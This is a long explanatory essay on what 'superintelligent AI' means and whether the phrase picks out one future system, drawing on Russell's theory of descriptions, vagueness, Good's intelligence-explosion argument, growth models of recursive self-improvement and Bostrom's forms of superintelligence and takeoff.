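# What "Superintelligent AI" Means, and Whether It Names One Future System

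## The terms, and what it takes for a phrase to pick out one thing

"Superintelligence" usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Philosophers, company executives, forecasters and legislators all use the word, often in sentences such as "when we build superintelligence, everything will change". Such sentences seem to refer to one future machine and the day its makers switch it on.

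Two people can agree with the same sentence about superintelligent AI and have different things in mind. One pictures a single program that thinks better than any living scientist. The other pictures hundreds of AI services from rival companies that improve a little each year and together come to do most of the world's research. They would disagree about which machine to inspect and when to start worrying, and the sentence doesn't settle either question.

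### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, notes that some people use the term more loosely, for any single model that can do many kinds of task.

Superhuman means better than humans at a stated task, even a single narrow one. The computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was superhuman at chess and useless for anything else. *AI as IA* (2025) lists it as a "domain-specific" superintelligence, which shows how easily the two words are used for the same thing. Superintelligence in the strict sense (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is broad. In Nick Bostrom's much-quoted definition, it greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The distinction matters because AISafety.info expects AI to become vastly superhuman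 at some important tasks while it is still weaker than people at others.

Three more terms concern the parts of a present-day AI. The model is the weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. An instance is one running copy of the model. The harness is the surrounding software that supplies tools and memory. People ordinarily lump these together. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper on how people recognise a chatbot's character, remarks that telling them apart takes more technical knowledge than most chatbot users plausibly have.

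### What "the" requires

A definite description is a phrase of the form "the so-and-so". The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, argued that "the", strictly used, involves uniqueness. To say that the father of Charles II was executed is to say that somebody fathered Charles II, that nobody else did, and that this man died by execution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) gives the general recipe. "The F is G" amounts to three claims: there is an F, at most one thing is F, and whatever is F is G. In logical notation:

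∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → x = y) ∧ Gx)

Someone who says that the first superintelligence will belong to an American company is therefore making three claims, and has probably thought only about the last, that it will belong to an American company.

"When we build superintelligence" has no "the". On its own, it is closer to Russell's "I met a man", which is true if the speaker met at least one man and leaves open how many. A later pronoun usually adds the implication that there is only one. According to the encyclopedia, after "A man came in the room", the "he" in "He turned on the TV" may stand for "the man who came in the room". Similarly, a speaker who says "when we build superintelligence, it will outwit us" moves from a claim that requires at least one system to a claim that requires exactly one.

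A phrase can pick out one system even if that system lies in the future. Russell's example is the centre of mass of the solar system at a given instant. Nobody has ever encountered that point, yet exactly one point fits the phrase. But people cannot name a future machine the way they name a person. On the account that the philosopher Saul Kripke suggested, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because someone first gave him the name and a chain of speakers passed it on, so the name still works when most of what a speaker believes about him is wrong. No such chain can yet start from a machine that nobody has built, so if the description is too loose to fit exactly one machine, nothing else determines which machine the phrase refers to.

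Philosophers have disputed Russell's analysis of "the" for more than a century, and some now doubt that the word adds anything to a sentence's literal meaning. One can give up his theory and still use the practical test of whether exactly one thing fits the phrase.

### How "the first superintelligence" could miss

A description may fit nothing, as in Russell's example, "the present King of France". "The first superintelligence" would fit nothing if nobody ever built one, or if the definition were too strict for any system to meet. If a superintelligence must beat humans in every respect, an AI that outdoes every physicist and every general but cannot judge whether a joke will offend does not qualify, however powerful it is. On Russell's account, if nothing fits the description, "the first superintelligence will be safe" and "the first superintelligence will be dangerous" are both false.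 "It is not true that the first superintelligence will be safe" can therefore mean that the machine will exist and be unsafe, or only that no machine will be both the first superintelligence and safe.

Several things might fit a phrase at once, as with "the only son" of a man who, in Russell's example, has ten children. Adding the word "first" picks out the earliest candidate unless there is a tie. Ties are easy to produce with software, because a company can finish one model and start a thousand instances of it in the same minute. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, asks whether seventeen instances of Anthropic's Claude are one agent or seventeen, and whether to count by model, by instance or by shared goals. Copying can also make it unclear which of two agents is the original, whether a laboratory copies only the weights, the weights with their standing instructions,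 or the whole conversation so far.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as one individual when a user talks to a chatbot. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), David Chalmers rejects the model as the individual, partly because a model is abstract and need not be running anywhere. He prefers the thread, a sequence of instances that handle one conversation in turn, even if the provider switches models partway through. *Where is the Mind?* itself favors the single instance. This dispute is about minds, and the answer could be different for capability, but any claim about a "first" system needs some account of what counts as one system.

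Finally, there may be no fact about which system came first, even once everyone agrees how to count. This is the problem of vagueness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets out the classic illustration. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not, and if two do not, three do not. Enough of these steps lead to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap, although no single step looks wrong.

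Suppose a developer saves a copy of its model every hour while training slowly improves it. The earliest copy can barely finish a sentence, and the last outperforms every human institution at everything. The model became superintelligent somewhere along the way, but it seems incredible that any single hour of training made it so.

Theories of vagueness differ on whether one of the saved copies was the first superintelligence. Epistemicists, among them Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate, so one copy was the first but nobody will ever know which. Most other theorists hold that in the middle of such a series there is no fact of the matter. On one of their theories, supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. Wherever the line is drawn, some copy is the earliest to cross it, so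 "exactly one copy was the first superintelligence" is true. But which copy that is depends on where the line is drawn, so it isn't true of any particular copy that it was the first. On this view, Russell's conditions could hold even though nobody could point to the machine.

All this depends on AI improving in small steps. If developers went straight from a system clearly below the line to one clearly above it, there would be no borderline systems, and the later system would clearly be the first superintelligence. Whether there will be a first superintelligence therefore depends partly on how smoothly AI improves, which is an empirical question.

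Vague words also have clear cases. Varzi (2003) points out in *Vagueness* that Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, although no exact number of hairs marks the difference. Similarly, a pocket calculator is not a superintelligence, while a system that did in a week, in every field, what the world's universities do in ten years would be one on almost any definition. The unclear cases in between may not matter until a decision depends on them. Williamson (2016) gives the example of a local council that charges someone with dumping a heap of sand in a public place, where the fine might depend on what "heap" means. A law that banned or licensed superintelligence would put AI developers in the same position.

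### Five questions, and an example

A speaker who uses the word can remove much of the looseness by answering five questions:

1. Better than whom?
2. At which tasks?
3. By how much?
4. What counts as one system?
5. Is there a first one?

Writers on the subject know about some of these questions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the questions of which tasks and "which humans" are meant, but leaves a detailed answer outside its scope. It uses AGI to mean roughly the level of the median human, and ASI to mean far above that level in a broad sense.

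The answers can determine whether the same AI counts as superintelligent, as an invented case shows. The AI drafts contracts, reads medical scans, proves theorems and writes software, each a hundred times faster than a median adult and with a tenth of the mistakes. It is far more capable than that adult at all of these tasks, and many people would call it superintelligent. But in a year it produces fewer findings than the whole field of cancer research, with its thousands of specialists, its laboratories and its decades of shared results. Measured against that field, the AI is not superintelligent.

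The remaining questions also affect the verdict. If the list of tasks includes bench work or courtroom argument, the AI may drop below the median adult on some of them. If it is compared with the best individual oncologist, it may be ahead, but not by a margin anybody would call "far". One instance loses to the whole field, but fifty thousand instances that share notes through a common harness might beat it, so the answer depends on whether those instances count as one system. As for the first question, last month's version did all of this slightly worse.

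For AGI there has been an attempt to run such a comparison systematically. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. (Conditions belong under the fourth question, since tools and memory come with the harness.) The paper then takes one claim, that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against five families of definition and one sceptical position:

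| What the definition looks at | Is the claim upheld? |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Yes |
| Place in a scheme of capabilities | No |
| Psychological test profile | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without labour-market evidence |
| Sceptical position | Refuses a yes-or-no answer |

The exact pattern deserves little weight, because Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 sources. The split has a more durable cause, which is that performance on tasks and efficiency at learning are different quantities. Better measurement of one will not settle a dispute about the other.

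### How many terms compete, and why the law cares

Maas's literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, found 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI as of 2023. Some terms describe the system's form, while others describe the technical route to it, its effects on society, or particular dangerous things it could do. AGI alone has about twenty definitions. Superintelligence has seven, which disagree on nearly every point raised by the five questions. One compares the system with the best human brains, while others compare it simply with humans. One requires superiority in all respects, another in almost every intellectual sphere. The required margin ranges from "significantly more intelligent" to a gap like that between people and insects.

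The review says such differences matter in law partly because courts in many countries read a legal term by its widely shared "ordinary meaning", which may not be what experts meant by it. That risk has recently grown for "superintelligence" because an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed the US government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as Folha de Pernambuco's *Superinteligência ou só um novo nome para a IA?* reported.

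The other reason is what the review calls governance misspecification. Lawmakers regulate one thing as a stand-in for another, and the stand-in fails to match what they want to control. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and its drafters banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

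For regulation, the Institute for Law & AI finds definitions tied to specific dangerous capabilities most promising, but it does not conclude that unsettled words are useless. Environmental policy exists even though "the environment" has no precise boundaries either.

Some AI safety researchers would go further and drop "intelligence" from discussions of catastrophic risk. They would speak of "capabilities" or "competence", so that "superintelligence" becomes "superhuman capabilities". They complain that "intelligence" invites arguments about consciousness and "real understanding", when the danger comes from what a system can do. They say it also makes people think of skill at mathematics, when skill at politics or deception might matter more. An opinion piece of October 2026, ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, raises a related concern, that "superintelligence" combines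 distinct capacities into one property that can simply be increased.

The change of wording would help with the second of the five questions, because "superhuman capabilities" prompts a listener to ask which ones. But a list of capabilities suggests that developers could leave out the dangerous ones, and even the people who favour the new wording expect planning, persuasion and deception to improve together as models grow. The change also doesn't help with the other four questions. "The first AI with superhuman capabilities" is still a definite description, and if arithmetic counts as a capability, engineers built a machine that fits it long before anyone spoke of AGI.

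## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine (1965)

Much of the later writing on superintelligence starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made about a single machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine and such machines to design all later ones. He thought it more likely than not that this would begin before 2000.

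### The definition and the argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with the cleverest individual human across all intellectual activities, but does not specify how large the margin must be.

Good had already noticed that such machines might be hard to count. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined machines that communicate so closely that they act as one, and wrote that it would then be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". The single machine in his writing was also partly a political hope. He wanted there to be only one in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would decide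 to connect themselves.

The argument of 1965 runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

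Quotations of Good's argument often omit the proviso in its last step. *Technological Singularity* (1993), by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, includes it, while Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) ends the quotation just before it. Without the proviso, the conclusion reads as a promise, but Good made it conditional on people being able to control the machine. He applied that condition only to the first machine, although its successors would soon be more powerful.

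Step 4 does not follow directly from step 3, because a machine that designs better machines than people can might still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap. If people designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it is a better designer than people, it can design a machine better than that one, and therefore better than itself.

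This works only if people designed the first machine unaided. If earlier AI helped, as is now usual, the new machine has to be a better designer than the people and their AI together. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote everything themselves in 2021–2023, then pasted in short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025–2026 used coding agents that could write entire files. Good separated a first machine that people design from later ones that machines design, but that division is hard to find in this history.

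### Skill at design and skill at everything

Good's definition requires superiority at every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only superiority at designing AI. A machine that designed AI brilliantly but could not understand a joke would work just as well in steps 3 and 4. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that the explosion would begin as soon as a machine was "good enough" to be put to work on designing a better one, and he did not mention it surpassing anyone at anything else.

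The system that starts the intelligence explosion may therefore not be the first to meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Suppose that in March a laboratory trains a system that designs AI models better than its entire research staff does, but writes poor legal briefs and misjudges people. The laboratory lets it design a successor, which designs another. A rival copies the methods, and in December the rival's system surpasses every human at everything. The March system started the explosion, but the rival's system is the first to meet Good's definition. A regulator who waited for such a machine before acting would start nine months after the explosion began.

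Conversely, a machine could surpass every individual researcher at AI design without setting off an intelligence explosion, either because the thousands of people who currently do the work together produce more than it does or because further improvements are too hard to find.

Some later definitions include self-improvement, which makes it easy to overlook that Good had to argue for it. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, define ultraintelligence as surpassing all human intelligence and also being able to improve one's own architecture. Under that definition, a machine that outdid everyone at everything might not count if its owners had locked its code.

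Chalmers separates the two skills in a version of the argument that does not rely on the notion of intelligence. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, so that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. It also requires that increases in this capacity lead to increases in the capacities people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war. The first requirement can hold without the second, since programming ability might increase greatly without improving much else. Chalmers regards the strength of such correlations as an open question.

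### From one machine to a series

Chalmers distinguishes three levels in the main version of his argument. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, which makes it roughly AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within further decades, unless something such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it.

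Good's reasoning supports the last step. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and each is more intelligent than its creator by at least a fixed amount, so the series eventually reaches AI++. If there is no sharp line between AI+ and what came before, Chalmers says, AI₁ can be any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator, so his argument doesn't require a definite first AI+. He adds that in principle the series could start below human level, with a system that is mediocre overall but good at improving itself.

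Good's argument implies that some machine in the series will be superintelligent, but which one depends on the threshold. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last and superintelligence means 100 times human level, the 49th generation is the first to qualify. At a threshold of 90 times human level it is the 48th, and at 110 times it is the 50th. Nobody has a reason to prefer one of these thresholds to another, and all three machines would be about equally alarming.

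The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He concedes that the thesis could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations followed.

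### Is there a moment?

A simple equation shows how much depends on these returns. Let x be an AI's capability, with x = 1 for human level, and let t be time in years:

dx/dt = x^p

The left side is the speed of progress, and the exponent p determines how much that speed rises as the AI doing the research gets better. If p = 0, better AI doesn't speed up research. If p = 1, doubling the AI's capability doubles the speed, and if p = 2, it quadruples the speed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the general method for finding how long AI takes to get from one capability level to another, which is to integrate 1/x^p from the starting level to the final one. The integral adds up the time needed for each small gain.

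| p | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 100 | Whole climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 years | 90 years | 99 years |
| 0.5 | 4.3 years | 13.7 years | 18 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 0.9 years | 33 days | 0.99 years |

With p = 2, the AI takes most of a year to go from human level to ten times human level, then about a month to reach a hundred times. A historian could reasonably call that month the moment superintelligence arrived. With p = 1, every tenfold gain takes the same 2.3 years, so no stretch stands out. With p = 0, going from human level to a hundred times that level takes a long human lifetime. But even the fastest climb is continuous, so we still have to decide where to draw the line.

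The times in the table are based on progress of one unit a year at human level. Halving that rate would double them all. A more serious problem is that the result depends on how one measures capability. Chalmers points out that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. The p = 1 row is an example, because x grows exponentially there while its logarithm grows linearly. Anyone who claims to know p therefore needs to say what x measures.

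For any p above 1, capability in the equation also reaches infinity on a definite date, which for p = 2 is exactly one year after human level. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. He also shows that it would require the time between one AI system and its improved successor to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training a new model always took at least two months, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it would come in separate steps. If the steps were large enough to skip the borderline cases, there would be a clear first superintelligence after all.

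### Would the growth last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. For a machine to become as far above humans as humans are above mice, growth would have to stay very fast while intelligence increased many times over, and he thinks nobody has given good reason to expect that. World population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a model published in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but the projections Thorstad cites have it levelling off at around 11 billion.

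He gives several reasons to expect AI research to slow in a similar way. Good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014 only because spending and staff grew enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove the problem, because the easy discoveries would already have been made. Bottlenecks would also slow progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, and physical laws limit how small a transistor can be.

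Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, such as in chess and Go ratings and in weather prediction. This is his weakest evidence, because the result depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

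Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is more damaging. Chalmers had supported proportionality by observing that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and could not have done his work.

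Defenders of an intelligence explosion can answer that they need less than Thorstad demands. Chalmers requires proportionality only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps fewer than a hundred. Ord similarly argues that accelerating growth may raise capability by many orders of magnitude before it levels off, in which case the acceleration would be what mattered. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* accepts that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption and that growth in finite systems normally levels off, but notes that nobody knows where this would begin for AI research.

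Thorstad seems right that the burden of proof lies with those who predict the mouse-sized gap. But many definitions of superintelligence require much less. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Building an AI that clearly beats the best human experts might take no more than that, and his argument gives little reason to doubt that someone will do it.

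### The evidence in 2026

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for research that needs no humans. Recursive self-improvement in the first sense is already happening.

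*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the term and asks whether progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power for training, stopped growing. It calls this self-sustaining acceleration. This is a stricter test than fast progress, since companies could be making fast progress by buying more chips each year.

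Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train an AI to a given level. It affects further progress in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. Each effect has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress is self-sustaining if

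(effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of discoveries on AI capability × effect of AI capability on new discoveries) > 1

The total on the left corresponds to p in the growth example. Growth dies out if the total is below 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues note that even complete automation of AI research would not guarantee a total above 1, which contradicts Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

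Cunningham and colleagues then put rough numbers into the model, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Productivity gains reported among AI engineers suggest that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would slightly more than double research productivity, while a 15% gain would quadruple it. The loop therefore appears to fall well short of sustaining itself, although they also find that the gain per point has been rising.

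These figures don't support strong conclusions. Two of the paper's co-authors, writing for METR in July, called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A more direct test is consistent with the 9% estimate. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, and that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. But the agents started from a March 2026 record, after human contributors had already made training about 33 times faster, so the easiest gains were gone.

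In their economic model, Cunningham and colleagues also describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at the narrow skills that improve AI while its broader, economically useful abilities lag behind. The self-improvement loop in Good's argument could then sustain itself for some time without producing a machine that meets his definition of ultraintelligent.

The self-improvement loop could also begin without anyone noticing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if the number is above 1, and its effects die away if the number is below 1. The number can pass 1 at any level of AI capability, and before any acceleration is visible. It depends on the whole research process, including how long a development cycle takes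 and how much of each improvement carries over to the next system, so it need not pass 1 when any particular machine arrives.

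## Nick Bostrom's definition and its three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined superintelligence several times, and his definitions differ on whether a group can count as a superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity among those fields. The intellect might run on a single computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

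That paper does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. Bostrom says that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A superintelligence can still have many parts, since he allows it to be a network of computers, but he does not explain what makes a network an intellect.

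Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives two general definitions. The first, which is tentative, covers any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The second, thirty pages later, covers intellects that greatly outperform "the best current human minds" across "many very general cognitive domains". An AI that far outdid every scientist, engineer and strategist but wrote bad novels and misread people's moods might meet only the second definition. Bostrom admits that even this wording is vague, as Wilks (2019) pointed out, and distinguishes three forms of superintelligence to make it more precise.

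### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces the workings of a human brain. At ten thousand times the speed of the original, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

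Speed alone may not satisfy his general definition, however. Suppose a fast emulation of a mediocre composer could write more symphonies in a day than Haydn did in his life. It would easily beat the best living composers at writing to a deadline, but its music would still be worse than theirs. Centuries of practice might make it a great composer, but that assumes that people can learn that much.

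A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Those systems include firms, academic communities and even humankind, all of which Bostrom already regards as collective intelligences, so increasing the world's population by half would not be enough. He imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the ability of Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people are alive there at once.

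Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excluded companies because of the kind of thing they are. His 2014 definition allows that kind of thing, but today's companies still aren't capable enough to qualify. *Are corporations superintelligent?*, an introductory article, explains that a company can design every part of a smartphone because the work can be divided into pieces that individual people can handle.

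Like the scientific community, MegaEarth would have failed Bostrom's 1998 test because nobody could have a conversation with it. In the book he calls MegaEarth a superintelligence, but he also says that such a population would need much closer integration to become "a unified intellect". His general definition covers only intellects, so either an intellect does not have to be unified or the definition leaves out one of his own examples.

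A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter. Bostrom describes its intelligence as at least as superior to ours as ours is to that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. More time or greater numbers would not close that gap. He gives the example of ants, which live in large, well-ordered societies without developing anything like human abilities. He also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal. There may similarly be some useful talent that no human has ever had. In his view, a mind that gained one as valuable as language would be superintelligent.

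### Are they one kind of thing?

Bostrom argues that each form could in time develop the technology to create the others. For example, MegaEarth's scientists could work out how to emulate a brain and run it fast, and the emulation could then spend thousands of subjective years designing a better mind. He concludes that the three forms have the same indirect reach, his term for what a system can eventually do by such means.

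The ability to create one another does not make the three forms one kind of thing. Bostrom grants that present-day humans have the same indirect reach, provided that they will eventually create some form of superintelligence, so by that test we would already belong to the same kind. However, any superintelligence could create the other forms much sooner than we could.

The three forms also differ in what they can do directly. Speed helps most with long series of steps that must be done in order, while a collective does best when the work divides into parts that different members can do at the same time. Some problems may be solvable only by a better mind. Bostrom doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one man wrote.

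*Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, suggests that Bostrom describes three ways for an intelligence to be better, much as a baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. Wilks likewise calls them attributes. This seems the right reading of the chapter, because one system could have all three. For example, a laboratory might design a mind of higher quality, run it on fast chips and connect a million copies. But any number of systems could have these attributes, so they don't identify a single system as a name would.

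Bostrom also changes the group to which he compares superintelligence. Later in the book, he adds the term "strong superintelligence" for a level of intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined.

| Term | Better than whom? | In what way? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (1998) | The best human brains | Much smarter in practically every field |
| Superintelligence (2014, later wording) | The best current human minds | Greatly better across many very general domains |
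| Speed superintelligence | A human intellect | Faster by several orders of magnitude |
| Collective superintelligence | Any current cognitive system | Vastly better across many very general domains |
| Quality superintelligence | A human mind | At least as fast, and vastly smarter |
| Strong superintelligence (2014) | All of humanity combined | Vastly more intelligent |

A collective therefore has to outperform existing organisations to qualify, while a fast emulation only has to outperform a person. Bostrom also defines a superintelligent collective relative to "current" systems, meaning those of the early twenty-first century, so a future civilisation could become superintelligent without outperforming its own contemporaries. He thinks humanity today might already come close if the standard were the people of the Pleistocene, when the world had at most a thousandth of its present population.

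### Ordinary and strong superintelligence on the takeoff curve

An AI far better than any individual human could still accomplish less than humanity as a whole. It would then be superintelligent in Bostrom's ordinary sense but not in his strong one. Bostrom earlier used "strong superintelligence" differently, so what he means by the phrase depends on the date of the text. In a 2005 postscript to the earlier paper, he called a sped-up brain emulation weakly superintelligent and reserved "strong" for a mind that was also functionally superior to a human one. That earlier sense is close to the book's "quality superintelligence" and involves no comparison with humanity as a whole.

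The book plots the rise of AI as a curve of capability over time. Bostrom's "takeoff" begins at the human baseline, the level of a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country. The civilisation baseline is higher and represents the combined intellectual capability of humanity. He fixes both baselines at roughly their 2014 levels. The takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, far above the civilisation baseline.

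Bostrom does not mark ordinary superintelligence on the curve. Since such an AI must greatly exceed the best individual humans, it belongs well above the human baseline, and presumably below the civilisation baseline. "The arrival of superintelligence" could therefore refer to a point partway through the takeoff or to the end of it. The difference hardly matters if the takeoff lasts a day, but if it lasts fifty years, the two points could be decades apart.

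Bostrom also describes a crossover, after which the AI's own work contributes more to its improvement than everybody else's. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, places the crossover before the civilisation baseline. Bostrom writes only that it may come at some point during the takeoff.

Bostrom introduces the curve as the capability of the most advanced AI system at each time, which could be one company's model this year and a rival's the next. It is easy to picture the curve as one machine's progress, and a few sentences later Bostrom writes about "the system" and its growth. He also says that, for his purposes, it makes no difference whether an AI improves itself or designs its successor. That is reasonable for studying how fast capability grows, but the difference matters for identifying which machine someone means by "the superintelligence", because a machine and its successor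 are two candidates.

### How fast the takeoff might be

A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff less likely than a fast or moderate one, though he does not exclude it. His reasoning starts from a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, whether by the AI, its developers or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant and all the optimization power comes from the AI, intelligence grows exponentially, as in the p = 1 case discussed with Good's argument.

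Bostrom also works through a faster case. Let I be the AI's intelligence and c the constant effort from outside. Before the crossover, he supposes, the AI doubles in capability every 18 months with c unchanged, which implies that it gets easier to improve as it gets better. In symbols, recalcitrance is 1/I, so the rate of growth is c divided by 1/I, or cI. At the crossover, the AI's own effort equals c and joins it:

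dI/dt = (c + I)I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the AI becomes a thousand times more capable in just under 18 months. The I² term in this equation makes growth accelerate as it did when p = 2.

The argument depends on whether recalcitrance would be low around human level, and Bostrom gives several reasons why it might be. Developers could buy more computers and run more copies. If a single missing insight had been holding the field back, finding it could produce a large jump. An AI that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, could read the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

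The library example depends on an AI reaching human level before it has read much. Developers have instead trained their models on vast amounts of text from the start, so much of the gain from reading has already been made. The argument from extra copies holds up better, because copying a finished model is still far cheaper than training one.

A contributor to *Superintelligence 6* objected that the effort put into many technologies keeps rising without any of them taking off, and that Bostrom's case is too qualitative to show why AI would be different. The objection is fair as a criticism of Bostrom's ratio, which has no units and would fit almost any history of progress. AI does differ in that it feeds back into AI research, but the strength of that feedback has to be measured, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is below the level at which acceleration sustains itself.

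### Where the single machine comes from

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes that people build "machine brains", but in the next sentence he refers to a single system, saying that the fate of humanity would depend on "the machine superintelligence". His definition doesn't justify the change to the singular, since it applies to any intellect that meets the standard, however many there are. The book later gives reasons for expecting only one, which concern how AI projects would compete.

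Bostrom asks whether there will be "one superintelligent power or many", a question he thinks remains open even once the speed of the takeoff is settled. He devotes a chapter to outcomes with several powers. In his argument for a single power, a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are great enough for it to achieve complete world domination, and a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level.

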